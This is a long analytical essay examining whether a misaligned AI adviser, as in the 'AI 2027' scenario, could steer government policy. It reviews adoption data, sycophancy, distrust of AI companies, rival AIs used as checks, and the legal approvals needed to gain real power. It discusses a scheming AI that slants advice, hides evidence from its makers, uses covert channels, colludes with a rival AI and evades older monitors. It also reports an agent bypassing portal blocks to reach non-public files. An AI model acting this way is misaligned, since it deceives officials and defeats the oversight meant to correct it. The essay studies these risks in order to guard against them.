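Language models already give uneven advice about foreign policy, though there is no sign that they do so deliberately. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that their recommendations are biased in ways that depend on the country and the scenario, particularly when military escalation is possible. These biases also differ between model families, so a government that switched suppliers might unintentionally shift its foreign policy a little.

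*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results, in which models differed widely from one another and were sensitive to which state was acting. It also describes a crisis simulation by Payne in which advanced models led opposing states. Under pressure, the models scaled back their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. An official who asked such a model for three options might see no concession among them, and would have no reason to think anything was missing.

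*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites another study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. This variation makes a biased adviser harder to notice, because any single odd recommendation could be chance. The bias should still show up over many runs. Suppose a model recommends escalation 60 percent of the time for one country and 50 percent for another in otherwise identical scenarios. A tester would need about 390 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A minister usually asks only once and so could not detect the bias, although a laboratory could run this test in an afternoon.

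*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also distorts advice. *Risks from AI persuasion* explains that companies might produce it unintentionally, because training a system on simple customer feedback rewards it for confirming what customers already think, including their mistakes. Purely sycophantic advice can't steer a whole government towards one goal, because it pushes hawks and doves in opposite directions. But it makes officials more confident in their first impressions, and a scheming AI could exploit that by agreeing only with the impressions that suit it.

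A tester could tell sycophancy apart from a model's own bias by asking the same question on behalf of users with different views. If the model recommends sanctions 70 percent of the time to users who favour them and 30 percent of the time to users who oppose them, it is being sycophantic, and the effect averages out if the two groups are equally large. If it recommends sanctions 70 percent of the time to both groups, it is not being sycophantic, but it may have a bias of its own, or sanctions may be the better policy. To tell which, the tester needs an independent view of the right answer.

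## Whether government bureaucracy would slow the adviser down

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027, and cabinet-level officials are using it by December. A month seems too short for a government to adopt a new AI system. Before officials can use it for their work, the government has to buy it, test its security, find computers approved for secret documents, and decide who keeps the records and who is responsible for mistakes. Then the officials have to change their habits. In the scenario, Pentagon procurement slows OpenBrain's work in late 2026, but no similar delay appears a year later.

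### Why governments adopt AI slowly

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, attributes governments' slow adoption of AI to scarce technical talent, complicated procurement, outdated computer systems, high security needs and burdensome legal requirements. Staff also gain little when a new tool works, so they hesitate to risk trying one. AI is harder to adopt than most technologies because it needs well-organised data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper.

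When Vaintrob wrote, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the gap was widening. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, leaving little for the rest of the government. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. Vaintrob still expected the government to fall further behind, because if AI improves faster each year, even a constant one-year delay means a growing gap in ability.

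Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with Sayash Kapoor, divide the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and the law. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor argue that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

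Assuming a smarter AI therefore doesn't answer the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if AI progress stays fast. When supporters of AI 2027 ask them what 2027 will look like, they reply that it will look much like 2025.

Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tried to speed up the government's adoption of AI. Musk boasted that AI would help him cut a trillion dollars of federal spending, but he had cut only a fraction of that when he left in May 2025. *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (Green, 2025) argues that officials had confused good test scores with usefulness. An employee at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for other agencies, described DOGE's new chatbot as "about as good as an intern". The paper also describes social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who often ignored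 an algorithm meant to help them decide which families to investigate. The algorithm predicted children's safety over two years, but the social workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now.

Agent-5 would have few of these faults, since it could learn what each office needs and do the work well. Green's remaining complaint is about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. American police have arrested Black men based on plainly wrong facial recognition matches, and one spent ten days in jail. DOGE's failure is therefore good evidence that weak tools spread slowly, but it doesn't suggest that officials would resist a strong one.

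### Nine months to add a chatbot

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was available from the start, and officials said other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), nearly nine months after the launch and almost four years after ChatGPT's public release. The approval, which covers only unclassified work, followed months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

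If OpenBrain faced the same delay, Agent-5 would reach officials in about August 2028. In December 2027 officials would still be consulting a system from around March, which in the story is Agent-3, a model that flatters its users but does not scheme against them. They would get poor advice on hard questions for most of a year before they got hostile advice.

OpenBrain might get approval sooner, because it is already an established defence contractor by then and an office that has approved one of its models may approve the next one faster. Agent-5 could also do much of the paperwork. But even if paperwork accounted for two-thirds of the nine months and Agent-5 finished it instantly, three months of testing, meetings and signatures would remain, so the scenario's single month still requires someone to waive the rules. The President and his cabinet could order many such exceptions, and in the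 story they want the tool.

The testing also offers less protection than its length suggests. ChatGPT and Grok had to meet Impact Level 5, a standard for safely storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. A model could meet that standard and still slant the summaries it writes.

### How quickly staff used it

Once the Pentagon had approved a model, its staff took to it quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025. About two months later there were more than a million, and all but one of the military services had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The count passed 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and later reached almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).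 The latest figure is more than 2 million users in one week, published on 24 September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is more than half of the department, which Michael says has 3.5 million people.

In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael explains that staff already used chatbots at home but didn't know where to find one at work or what the rules allowed. He says "we just blew through that". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also pushed hard for adoption. His January 2026 memorandum, quoted in Savage Minds' hostile opinion piece *Perilous Surrender*, calls for an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the military.

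The totals are weak evidence of how much each person relies on the AI. In June, Michael claimed that 1.5 million people were using it every day. But the Defense Department said 1.6 million people had used the platform at all in its first six months. They had generated "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user wrote 12 to 56 prompts in six months, or at most about two a week. In AI 2027, cabinet members talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. The September figure is better evidence of regular use, but it may include people who asked only one question that week.

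Much of the work is routine. Michael's examples include writing job descriptions and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he says takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent, built for a White House task force on the football World Cup, that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

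Reports like these are one of the main ways senior people learn what is happening. Someone who spends 200 hours reading the source papers knows what the finished report leaves out, but someone who prepares it in five hours may not, and the members of Congress who read it won't. Those members could be taking an AI's advice even if they have never used a chatbot.

Michael said that every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field, now also has access to AI. He said people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", though AI could advise on when to strike a target that someone else has chosen. This role is narrower than Agent-5's, but advice on timing can influence whether an attack happens before or after a round of talks.

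Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages help explain why the Pentagon could move so fast. The stages separate people learning to use a tool from institutions changing their structure or rules around it, which is slower and less predictable because many people have to agree. The user figures reflect only the learning, and that may be all an adviser needs, since an official can act on a briefing without reorganising a department. Institutional change would matter more if the AI needed factories built or laws changed.

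The Pentagon's records remain an obstacle. In October 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency was still trying to create a single authoritative source for its supply data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. The agency's chief information officer said its processes were so inconsistent that it had trouble sharing information internally. Agent-5 could learn a great deal from its conversations with officials, but many of them don't know what is in their own warehouses. This counts against the scenario's claim that Agent-5 knows everything important in the US government within a few months.

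Civilian agencies have also found it easier to buy AI. On 27 October 2026, the General Services Administration agreed a 40 percent discount on Anthropic's Claude for federal agencies in all three branches, and for state and local bodies. An earlier offer had cost eligible federal agencies $1 per user. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's unverified claims that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown roughly twentyfold in a year. If that growth were from 1,000 users to 20,000, Claude would still reach only about 1 percent of a civilian workforce of roughly two million.

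### Leaders who consult a chatbot themselves

A head of government can consult AI without waiting for the bureaucracy. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes his examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, which relays a Guardian report, his spokesperson replied that Kristersson did not enter sensitive information.

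In March 2025, New Scientist published the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. He had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. He had also asked it to explain terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion". His department said that the tool didn't replace the advice he got from officials.

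These are ordinary questions that the two men needed only a phone to ask, and none of the answers is known to have changed a policy. But a question like Kristersson's "What have others done?" lets the chatbot choose which countries to mention, and the chatbot's maker has a commercial interest in the answer to Kyle's question about slow AI adoption. An adviser with its own goals could have a lot of influence through its answers to questions like these.

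Public records law gives some protection. A minister who knows that journalists may read his chats has a reason to keep them dull, and researchers could check published chats for slanted answers. Neither safeguard would cover a classified conversation about Chinese weapons, at least not for many years.

Secrecy also limits private use. A leader who follows Kristersson's rule gets general opinions from a system that doesn't know what his intelligence agencies know. Such a system might influence a school reform, but it would have trouble directing an arms race. Agent-5 needs its access to classified material to do that, so in AI 2027 it would still have to go through the government's approval process, even though leaders can use AI on their phones.

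### The few people who matter

Adoption figures for millions of staff are a poor guide to this scenario, because an AI adviser would need very few users. The relevant leaders are about 25 people at cabinet level, the eight Joint Chiefs of Staff, the 11 heads of combatant commands and perhaps 30 congressional leaders and committee chairs. They total fewer than 80, equivalent to about 0.002 percent of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people. How much they depend on an AI could have little to do with how much the rest of the government uses it.

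Equipping 80 people is much easier than equipping three million. A few secure rooms would be enough, with no mass training and no need to connect hundreds of old databases. Senior officials also have assistants who can learn the system for them.

But these officials handle the most sensitive information, and approval to use AI with it is the hardest to get. Michael says that secret and top-secret work requires special computing centres that are physically cut off from other systems. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Goargula AI News (2026), a news aggregator, reports that in May 2026 the department was also expanding agreements with eight companies to put advanced models on classified networks. If these projects go well, they could remove most of this obstacle before anything like Agent-5 exists.

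An air gap would still weaken the adviser, because a copy in a Pentagon computer centre couldn't easily pass what a general had said to the copy advising a senator. In the story, Agent-5 gets around this with hidden channels, but its plan then depends on defeating the government's security as well as winning its trust.

Slow adoption within departments would also help. If 80 people use Agent-5 and their departments don't, thousands of experienced staff still form their own views. A defence analyst who has spent ten years studying Chinese missiles might notice that the secretary's latest briefing doesn't match the intelligence. Once the analyst's office uses the same AI, its second opinion is worth much less. A government worried about a hostile adviser could therefore gain more from keeping some offices off the system than from delaying everyone's access by a few months.

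### How delay can help the adviser

Vaintrob argues that slow adoption can make later adoption more dangerous. A government that delays using AI has fewer experts and less experience, and in a crisis it may adopt much stronger systems with little time to test them. The race with China in AI 2027 is such a crisis. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

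Governments also choose many of these barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external, so their argument is partly advice to governments. A defence secretary who orders an "AI-first" military is rejecting that advice. He can't quickly produce more engineers or clean up old databases, but he can shorten reviews and tell people that using AI is part of their job.

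A bureaucracy can adopt AI quickly even when its oversight lags. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon unit that oversees responsible use of AI. In February 2026, when GenAI.mil already had more than a million users, the unit had filled three of its ten posts. By April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 actions in its responsible AI plan, according to UA.News' *GAO*, a summary of a Defense News report. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. They agreed that the unit needed more staff but did not expect to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

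This staff shortage considerably weakens the inertia objection, because bureaucracy would slow the people who are supposed to catch the AI as well as the AI itself. Suppose officials need six months to notice that an adviser is slanting its advice and another three to replace it. The adviser then has nine months of influence, whether it arrived in December 2027 or August 2028. If everything in government took twice as long, the adviser would arrive later but have 18 months of influence.

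The delay before the adviser arrives helps only if somebody acts during it. In the story, Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027, about two months before its own leaders start consulting Agent-5. A delay like ChatGPT's would give Congress ten months. Investigators could question OpenBrain's safety team and hire outside experts to test the system while the legislators they report to still got their advice from people. OpenBrain would keep using Agent-5 in the meantime, so ten months of hearings without a decision would mostly benefit the company.

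A government can remove a product quickly when its leaders want to. In early 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after a dispute over contract terms. But that dispute was public, and the department had other suppliers. Officials who depended on Agent-5 would have to act on much less evidence, and without an approved replacement, they might have to work without an AI adviser for months.

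## Whether distrust of AI and its makers would block its influence

Leaders can waive a slow approval process if they want an AI adviser badly enough. Several critics of *AI 2027* doubt that leaders would want one or believe what it told them. An adviser built by a large technology company would face politicians who know that advisers have interests of their own, agencies that protect their authority, opposition parties looking for something to attack, and many voters who dislike AI.

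### The case for a backlash

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that the faster AI develops, the more resistance it will meet. He notes that weaving machines arrived suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, whereas farm machinery spread slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work. In *AI 2027*, by the time a cheap AI office worker goes on sale, the President is so committed to AI that he ignores pleas to regulate it. Leicht says this "mischaracterizes the incentives" of leading politicians. He expects that an administration that appeals to voters worried about their jobs would crack down on AI. If it didn't, the Democratic candidate in 2028 or a state government could gain power by promising to. Gatlen similarly complains in *AI 2027 Response* that the story's politicians and chief executives "seem to be PR-proof".

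Leicht is writing about regulation, though, and a government could restrict AI in offices and factories while its leaders kept consulting an AI in private. A crackdown would still hurt the adviser indirectly. Leicht argues that AI companies need to sell widely to justify the enormous investments they ask for, so a company that lost its customers would have trouble paying for the next system. A president who had campaigned against AI would also be embarrassed if voters learned that he consulted one about his decisions.

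It is uncertain whether Congress would act in time. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht said before the 2026 midterm elections that many policymakers in both parties were "still hiding" because they didn't know which way opinion was moving or what to propose. He expected them to study the polling afterwards and take up the issue in the next Congress. That Congress first meets in January 2027, five months before OpenBrain's staff start deferring to Agent-3 in the scenario. It would have time to act before December, but not much. In the scenario, Congress sends its first subpoenas in October.

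In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee is jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. A reviewer in Inference Magazine calls this "extremely unrealistic", since nuclear powers know how dangerous it is for a rival to fear losing its deterrent. Both governments would want to inspect each other's systems and keep the competition commercial. The reviewer finds the scenario less frightening because its bad outcomes depend on irresponsible leaders, but admits that it is hard to say what a responsible leader would do. A pause, national regulation and global governance all face sensible objections. This difficulty makes the reviewer's argument somewhat less reassuring, because a leader who can't identify the responsible choice has more reason to ask a very capable adviser.

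Others doubt that people would hand over power at all. Rachel Lomasky, a data scientist, writes in an essay reposted as Kritik Bakis' *AGI* (2025) that people are "notoriously reluctant to turn their affairs over". She is responding to the political theorist Charles Rubin rather than to *AI 2027*, and she allows that frustration with politicians and automation bias might together overcome this reluctance. In the adviser scenarios, officials accept one recommendation at a time and keep the right to refuse the next, so even someone who would never sign away formal authority could lose most of their real authority.

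### Doubting the wrong claim

Officials can distrust AI companies and still be open to influence from a misaligned AI. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their AIs under control. They also cite an AI policy adviser they know, who said in June 2025 that Congress, apart from some important members, generally did not seem to believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

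This is one person's impression, reported by two authors who want governments to intervene. If it is right, legislators doubted the companies' most alarming claim, about how powerful AI could become, but accepted their most reassuring one, that it was under control. Someone who holds both beliefs would see AI as a useful but overhyped product. An official who thinks a chatbot could never outwit anyone has little reason to guard against it. That disbelief would also fade once the systems became obviously powerful, while the belief that the companies controlled them might survive.

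Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI developers and policymakers each expect the other to deal with the danger. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk of human extinction "pretty high" but argued that a higher risk makes people more likely to rally against it. Policymakers tend to assume that the engineers will solve it. An official who shares that assumption can worry about AI and still see no need to question an AI's advice.

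Distrust of China can also keep leaders from acting on their distrust of AI. After reading *AI 2027*, Vice President JD Vance discussed it with the columnist Ross Douthat, who asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical reply on LessWrong, treats his answer as proof that the scenario failed to make leaders take a pause seriously. A commenter there disagreed and found it very encouraging that a vice president had not immediately dismissed the idea.

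Both readings are possible, but an adviser could exploit the way Vance framed the choice. Suppose an official sees a 20 percent chance that the AI is hostile and a 30 percent chance that China would win the race during a pause, and considers these outcomes equally bad. If the official assumes that pausing removes the first danger and continuing removes the second, the official will continue. The AI can get this result without reducing the official's suspicion of it, as long as it keeps the estimate for China above 20 percent. Agent-5 could do so by reporting on terrifying Chinese weapons.

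Political parties face a smaller version of this dilemma. *AI in Government* (2025), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, supports efforts to make the Democratic Party less dependent on technology companies' money, but warns that also rejecting their technology would risk "unilateral disarmament". A party that took this advice could campaign against OpenBrain's owners while its staff used OpenBrain's product.

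### What voters' distrust can do

AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* reports that most polls show an unprecedented wariness of AI, in contrast to the arrival of radio, television and the internet. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts more hostility as people lose their jobs, since even the optimistic forecasts involve real hardship for some of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman has predicted that "whole categories of jobs" will disappear.

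Polls about AI in general are a poor measure of whether people trust the assistant they use every day. Americans have similarly long given Congress low ratings while re-electing most of their own representatives. Pentagon staff took up AI very quickly, so public wariness hasn't kept people from using it at work. The adviser needs the confidence of only a few dozen senior officials, who might well trust it more than the average voter does.

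Voters could still remove those officials or make them afraid to be seen with the AI. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain terrible poll numbers but has the company carry on almost as before. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the low approval confuses him and seems wrong, because he expects AI companies and their models to be better at public relations. In his version, by 2028 many people regard an AI as a partner or a good friend, and opponents of AI keep quiet for fear of being ostracised.

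Harms's version assumes a more doubtful ability than *AI 2027* does, because it relies on superpersuasion, which the scenario deliberately leaves out. His comments on the public mood before then are easier to accept. He points out that when a fifth of Americans in the story name AI as the country's most important problem, the vast majority still don't. He also thinks Donald Trump is wildly unpredictable, and finds the scenario's idea that Trump would defer to his advisers "too sane/predictable". Such a president would be hard for any adviser to steer reliably, and hard for the safety researchers to convince.

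### What governments did in 2026

Governments had reason to distrust AI companies in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

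OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days later, and the government's own systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Altman. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government set up a taskforce to urgently review how it handles AI incidents, and began a forensic investigation with the help of its signals intelligence agency. The government services minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. But Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, reassured the public that the impact was "relatively minor".

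Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This distrust led to more supervision and better security, though none of the measures announced in September would stop a minister from asking ChatGPT about health spending. That is defensible, since the harm was small and answering questions is different from breaking into a website. But it means a government can be angry with an AI company and still take advice from its products.

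The ministers also depended on OpenAI to tell them about the breach. The company found it during a review that it began after its AI attacked numerous platforms in July, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. If OpenAI had not looked, or had not told anyone, Australia might never have found out. In *AI 2027* the company would have nothing to report, because Agent-5 controls the evidence that its makers see. Agent-5 also avoids the kind of recklessness that exposed the OpenAI agent. Incidents like the Medicare breach may therefore help governments catch reckless systems, but they may not help much with one as careful as Agent-5.

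The Hugging Face attack did not keep OpenAI out of the American government either. Less than two months later, despite the bad headlines, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, giving staff at the country's largest government department another OpenAI product. The attack may have delayed the approval or tightened its terms.

The Pentagon treated Anthropic more harshly when it ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. But it did so because of the dispute over contract terms, not because it suspected the AI of having its own goals. Anthropic later made a discount deal with the government's purchasing agency, so it could still gain customers in other departments.

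Of these cases, only the dispute with Anthropic led a government to remove an AI it was using, and the Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to. This fits the scenarios fairly well, since OpenBrain's customers in *AI 2027* have no comparable alternative to Agent-5 and would lose a lot by acting on a suspicion. If several companies were about equally good, as Lifland now expects, officials could replace an adviser they distrusted within days. Distrust would then be much more effective at blocking a misaligned AI's influence, provided that the replacement was trustworthy.

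### Using one AI to check another

Lomasky expects competition between companies to restrain any dangerous AI, and quotes James Madison's line that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Governments already organise distrust in this way, for example by making it an auditor's duty to doubt the treasurer. A second AI could similarly be used to check an AI adviser.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes the most detailed argument for this. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will become as powerful as the scenario claims. He objects that the leading AI's economic and destructive power grows enormously, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves seems hardly to change. He argues that a world that can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario's can, should be able to protect itself much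 better than ours can.

He begins with the biological attack that kills almost everyone in 2030. Better ventilation and air filtering might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and even crude improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he says would stop even measles from spreading. He doesn't claim that people would be safe, but the risk that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This argument fits Agent-5 well, since in the story it puts reliability far above speed.

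The defence works only if local authorities run their own security, if the AI can't hack all of them at once, and if it doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. To meet the last condition, which concerns the adviser directly, Buterin proposes giving people an AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superintelligent persuader would have a slightly less intelligent analyst to help. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example.

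Equipping a whole population this way would take years. Buterin points out that in a crisis as short as the one in *AI 2027*, it may be enough to equip the decision-makers: politicians, civil servants, and some programmers and others inside companies. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes two similar proposals for governments in *Import AI 451*. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants developers to build AI tools for policymakers and test them on the kinds of information that governments use. Google researchers argue that governments will need AI systems designed with values such as transparency and due process, to check the AIs of private companies and of other branches of government. An AI that worked for Congress could then check what the President's AI had told him.

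Hall also sees a difficulty in a few private companies owning the infrastructure. A company might not want its AI to recommend a policy that would hurt the company. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a post about similar ideas, expresses doubt that Claude would suggest a pause in AI development to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, even if a pause were the right decision. To be a useful check, the second AI would need to come from a different maker than the first or run on the government's own computers.

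An AI used to check the adviser would also have to be close to it in capability. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 notices suspicious behaviour in its immediate successor, Agent-4, but the older AIs that monitor Agent-5 find nothing. If the story is a guide, a checker can help only if it is no more than one generation behind. Buterin wants AI technology to spread because he thinks defence is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. But he doesn't conclude that speeding up the best systems is good just because they are open source.

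### How a rival adviser could fail

Buterin's argument depends on the strongest AI having a strong rival that is on people's side. He says that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in people's buildings. In the race ending of AI 2027, the second-strongest AI belongs to China, is also misaligned, and has agreed to help the American one.

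Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could reach such an agreement. The weaker one would struggle to check whether the stronger one was cheating when they designed their joint successor. They would also have to combine two sets of values that nobody knows how to extract, and do it before human overseers became suspicious. Gatlen suggests that they might prefer a lottery. For example, a fight might have a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of ending in victory for Agent-5 and a 10 percent chance of ending in victory for the Chinese AI. Drawing lots at odds of 80 to 20 and deleting the loser would double each one's chance of survival. But neither could be sure that the loser would really be gone, and no stronger party exists to enforce the result.

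Two AIs need much less trust in each other to give slanted advice together than to build a successor together. Each only has to keep quiet about the other's slant, and would soon notice if the other spoke up. This works best when they serve different countries, because neither government can switch off the other's adviser. If both advise the same president, each has a strong reason to betray the other, since the one that remained would be the president's only adviser. A government could encourage such betrayal by promising to replace any adviser it catches lying. It might then be left with a single adviser just as disloyal as the one it removed, so it would need a third AI to fill the vacancy.

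Using honest rival AIs as a check also has a problem, because officials would have to decide which AI to believe. Suppose a government receives 1,000 recommendations a year from its main adviser, and 10 of them are slanted. A good rival objects to 8 of those 10, but also mistakenly objects to 5 percent of the other 990. That makes about 58 objections, of which only 8, or roughly one in seven, are justified. An official who investigated every objection would catch most of the slanted advice, but there is about a one in five chance that the first ten objections would all be false alarms, and an official who gave up at that point would catch none.

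Harms predicts many alarms about misaligned AI, all of them so ambiguous that powerful people give up and learn to ignore them. The Australian government did not ignore the Medicare breach, but that case was unusually clear, with a date, a list of files and a confession from the company. A rival AI would more often object that, for example, an estimate of Chinese missile production seems 15 percent too high, and the main adviser could reply with forty pages defending the estimate.

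Officials may also choose the AI that agrees with them. If one adviser said that a pause was dangerous and another said that it was necessary, a president who wanted to win the race could easily decide that the first had better judgement. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* points out that governments often ignore correct advice from people, citing the Trump administration's tariffs. An honest AI would need listeners who were willing to hear bad news, and a good argument might not make them willing.

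A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens when its advisers disagree. For example, it could require hard-to-reverse decisions to wait until human staff with their own sources have reported. Most disagreements would delay a decision by a few days. In the race with China, a president could still waive the rule, and the adviser that recommended the decision would probably have a good argument for waiving it.

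## What it takes to turn accepted advice into power

An AI can't open a weapons factory by itself, even if officials always accept its advice. Someone with legal authority has to sign an order, pass a law or amend a contract. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs four such decisions after it wins officials' trust: more autonomy, permission from the military to act without human approval, economic zones free of ordinary rules, and a treaty that replaces the American and Chinese AIs with a joint successor.

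### Who would have to agree

| Decision | Who has formal authority in the United States | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy for Agent-5 | OpenBrain's leaders and the Oversight Committee | The President, through the defence contract; Congress or a state, by passing a law |
| Military use with humans out of the loop | The President and the Secretary of Defense | Congress, by banning it or refusing the money |
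| Special economic zones | Congress, federal agencies, states and cities, each for its own rules | Any of them, or a court if somebody sues |
| A treaty that replaces both AIs | The President, with two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |

Giving the AI more autonomy requires the fewest people to agree. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee by amending an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible kind of defence contract that avoids most procurement law. Congress never votes on the amendment, and ten committee members can decide how much autonomy the AI gets without anyone else. Congress could still pass a law to restrain OpenBrain, but if the President vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of both houses.

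Military deployment is mostly up to the President, as commander in chief, and the Secretary of Defense. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review most new ones. But the directive is the department's own policy, so it can be waived or rewritten internally. Congress has a stronger check because it controls military funding, and the Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Judges usually stay out of disputes about how to run a war.

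The zones are much harder to set up. No American official alone can suspend the rules in a large area, because environmental and labour laws come from Congress, while states and cities control most zoning and building permits. Neighbours, unions and competitors can also sue. The federal government could avoid some local rules by building on its own land, which covers more than a quarter of the country, but it would still need Congress to exempt the factories from federal law.

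The REAL ID Act of 2005 is a precedent for such an exemption. It let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would delay the building of barriers at the border, so one official could set aside dozens of laws. It also left opponents little room to sue. A similar act for weapons factories would remove most of the obstacles to Agent-5's zones at once, although it would exempt whole industries rather than border barriers.

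Congress also couldn't stop the zones just by refusing to pay for them, because in the scenario Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in them. Displaced workers move in for very high salaries. By late 2029, when the zones spread around the world, the early investors are trillionaires, and many powerful people therefore want more zones.

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which does sometimes reject them. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests. Presidents often avoid the two-thirds rule by making agreements on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses, but American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that significantly limits the country's forces. The scenario's deal ends an arms build-up, so the President would need approval from either the Senate or both houses. He might well get it, since both countries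 by then have many frightening new weapons and the treaty promises peace.

This treaty would be unusually hard to leave. An American president can normally withdraw from an arms treaty and start building weapons again. In *AI 2027*, a country that backed out when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as everything its rival had. By that point, the President could still announce a withdrawal but might be unable to carry it out.

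The humans keep their formal authority almost to the end. In early 2030, when the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, Consensus-1 still gets permission before it expands into areas where people live. It has little trouble getting it, because it has captured the government and the media.

Of the four decisions, setting up the zones seems the most likely point for the plan to fail. It requires the cooperation of the most people, and Agent-5 needs the zones before it has an army of robots. The scenario has both countries set them up in 2028 but describes no lawsuits or votes.

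### How an adviser comes to decide

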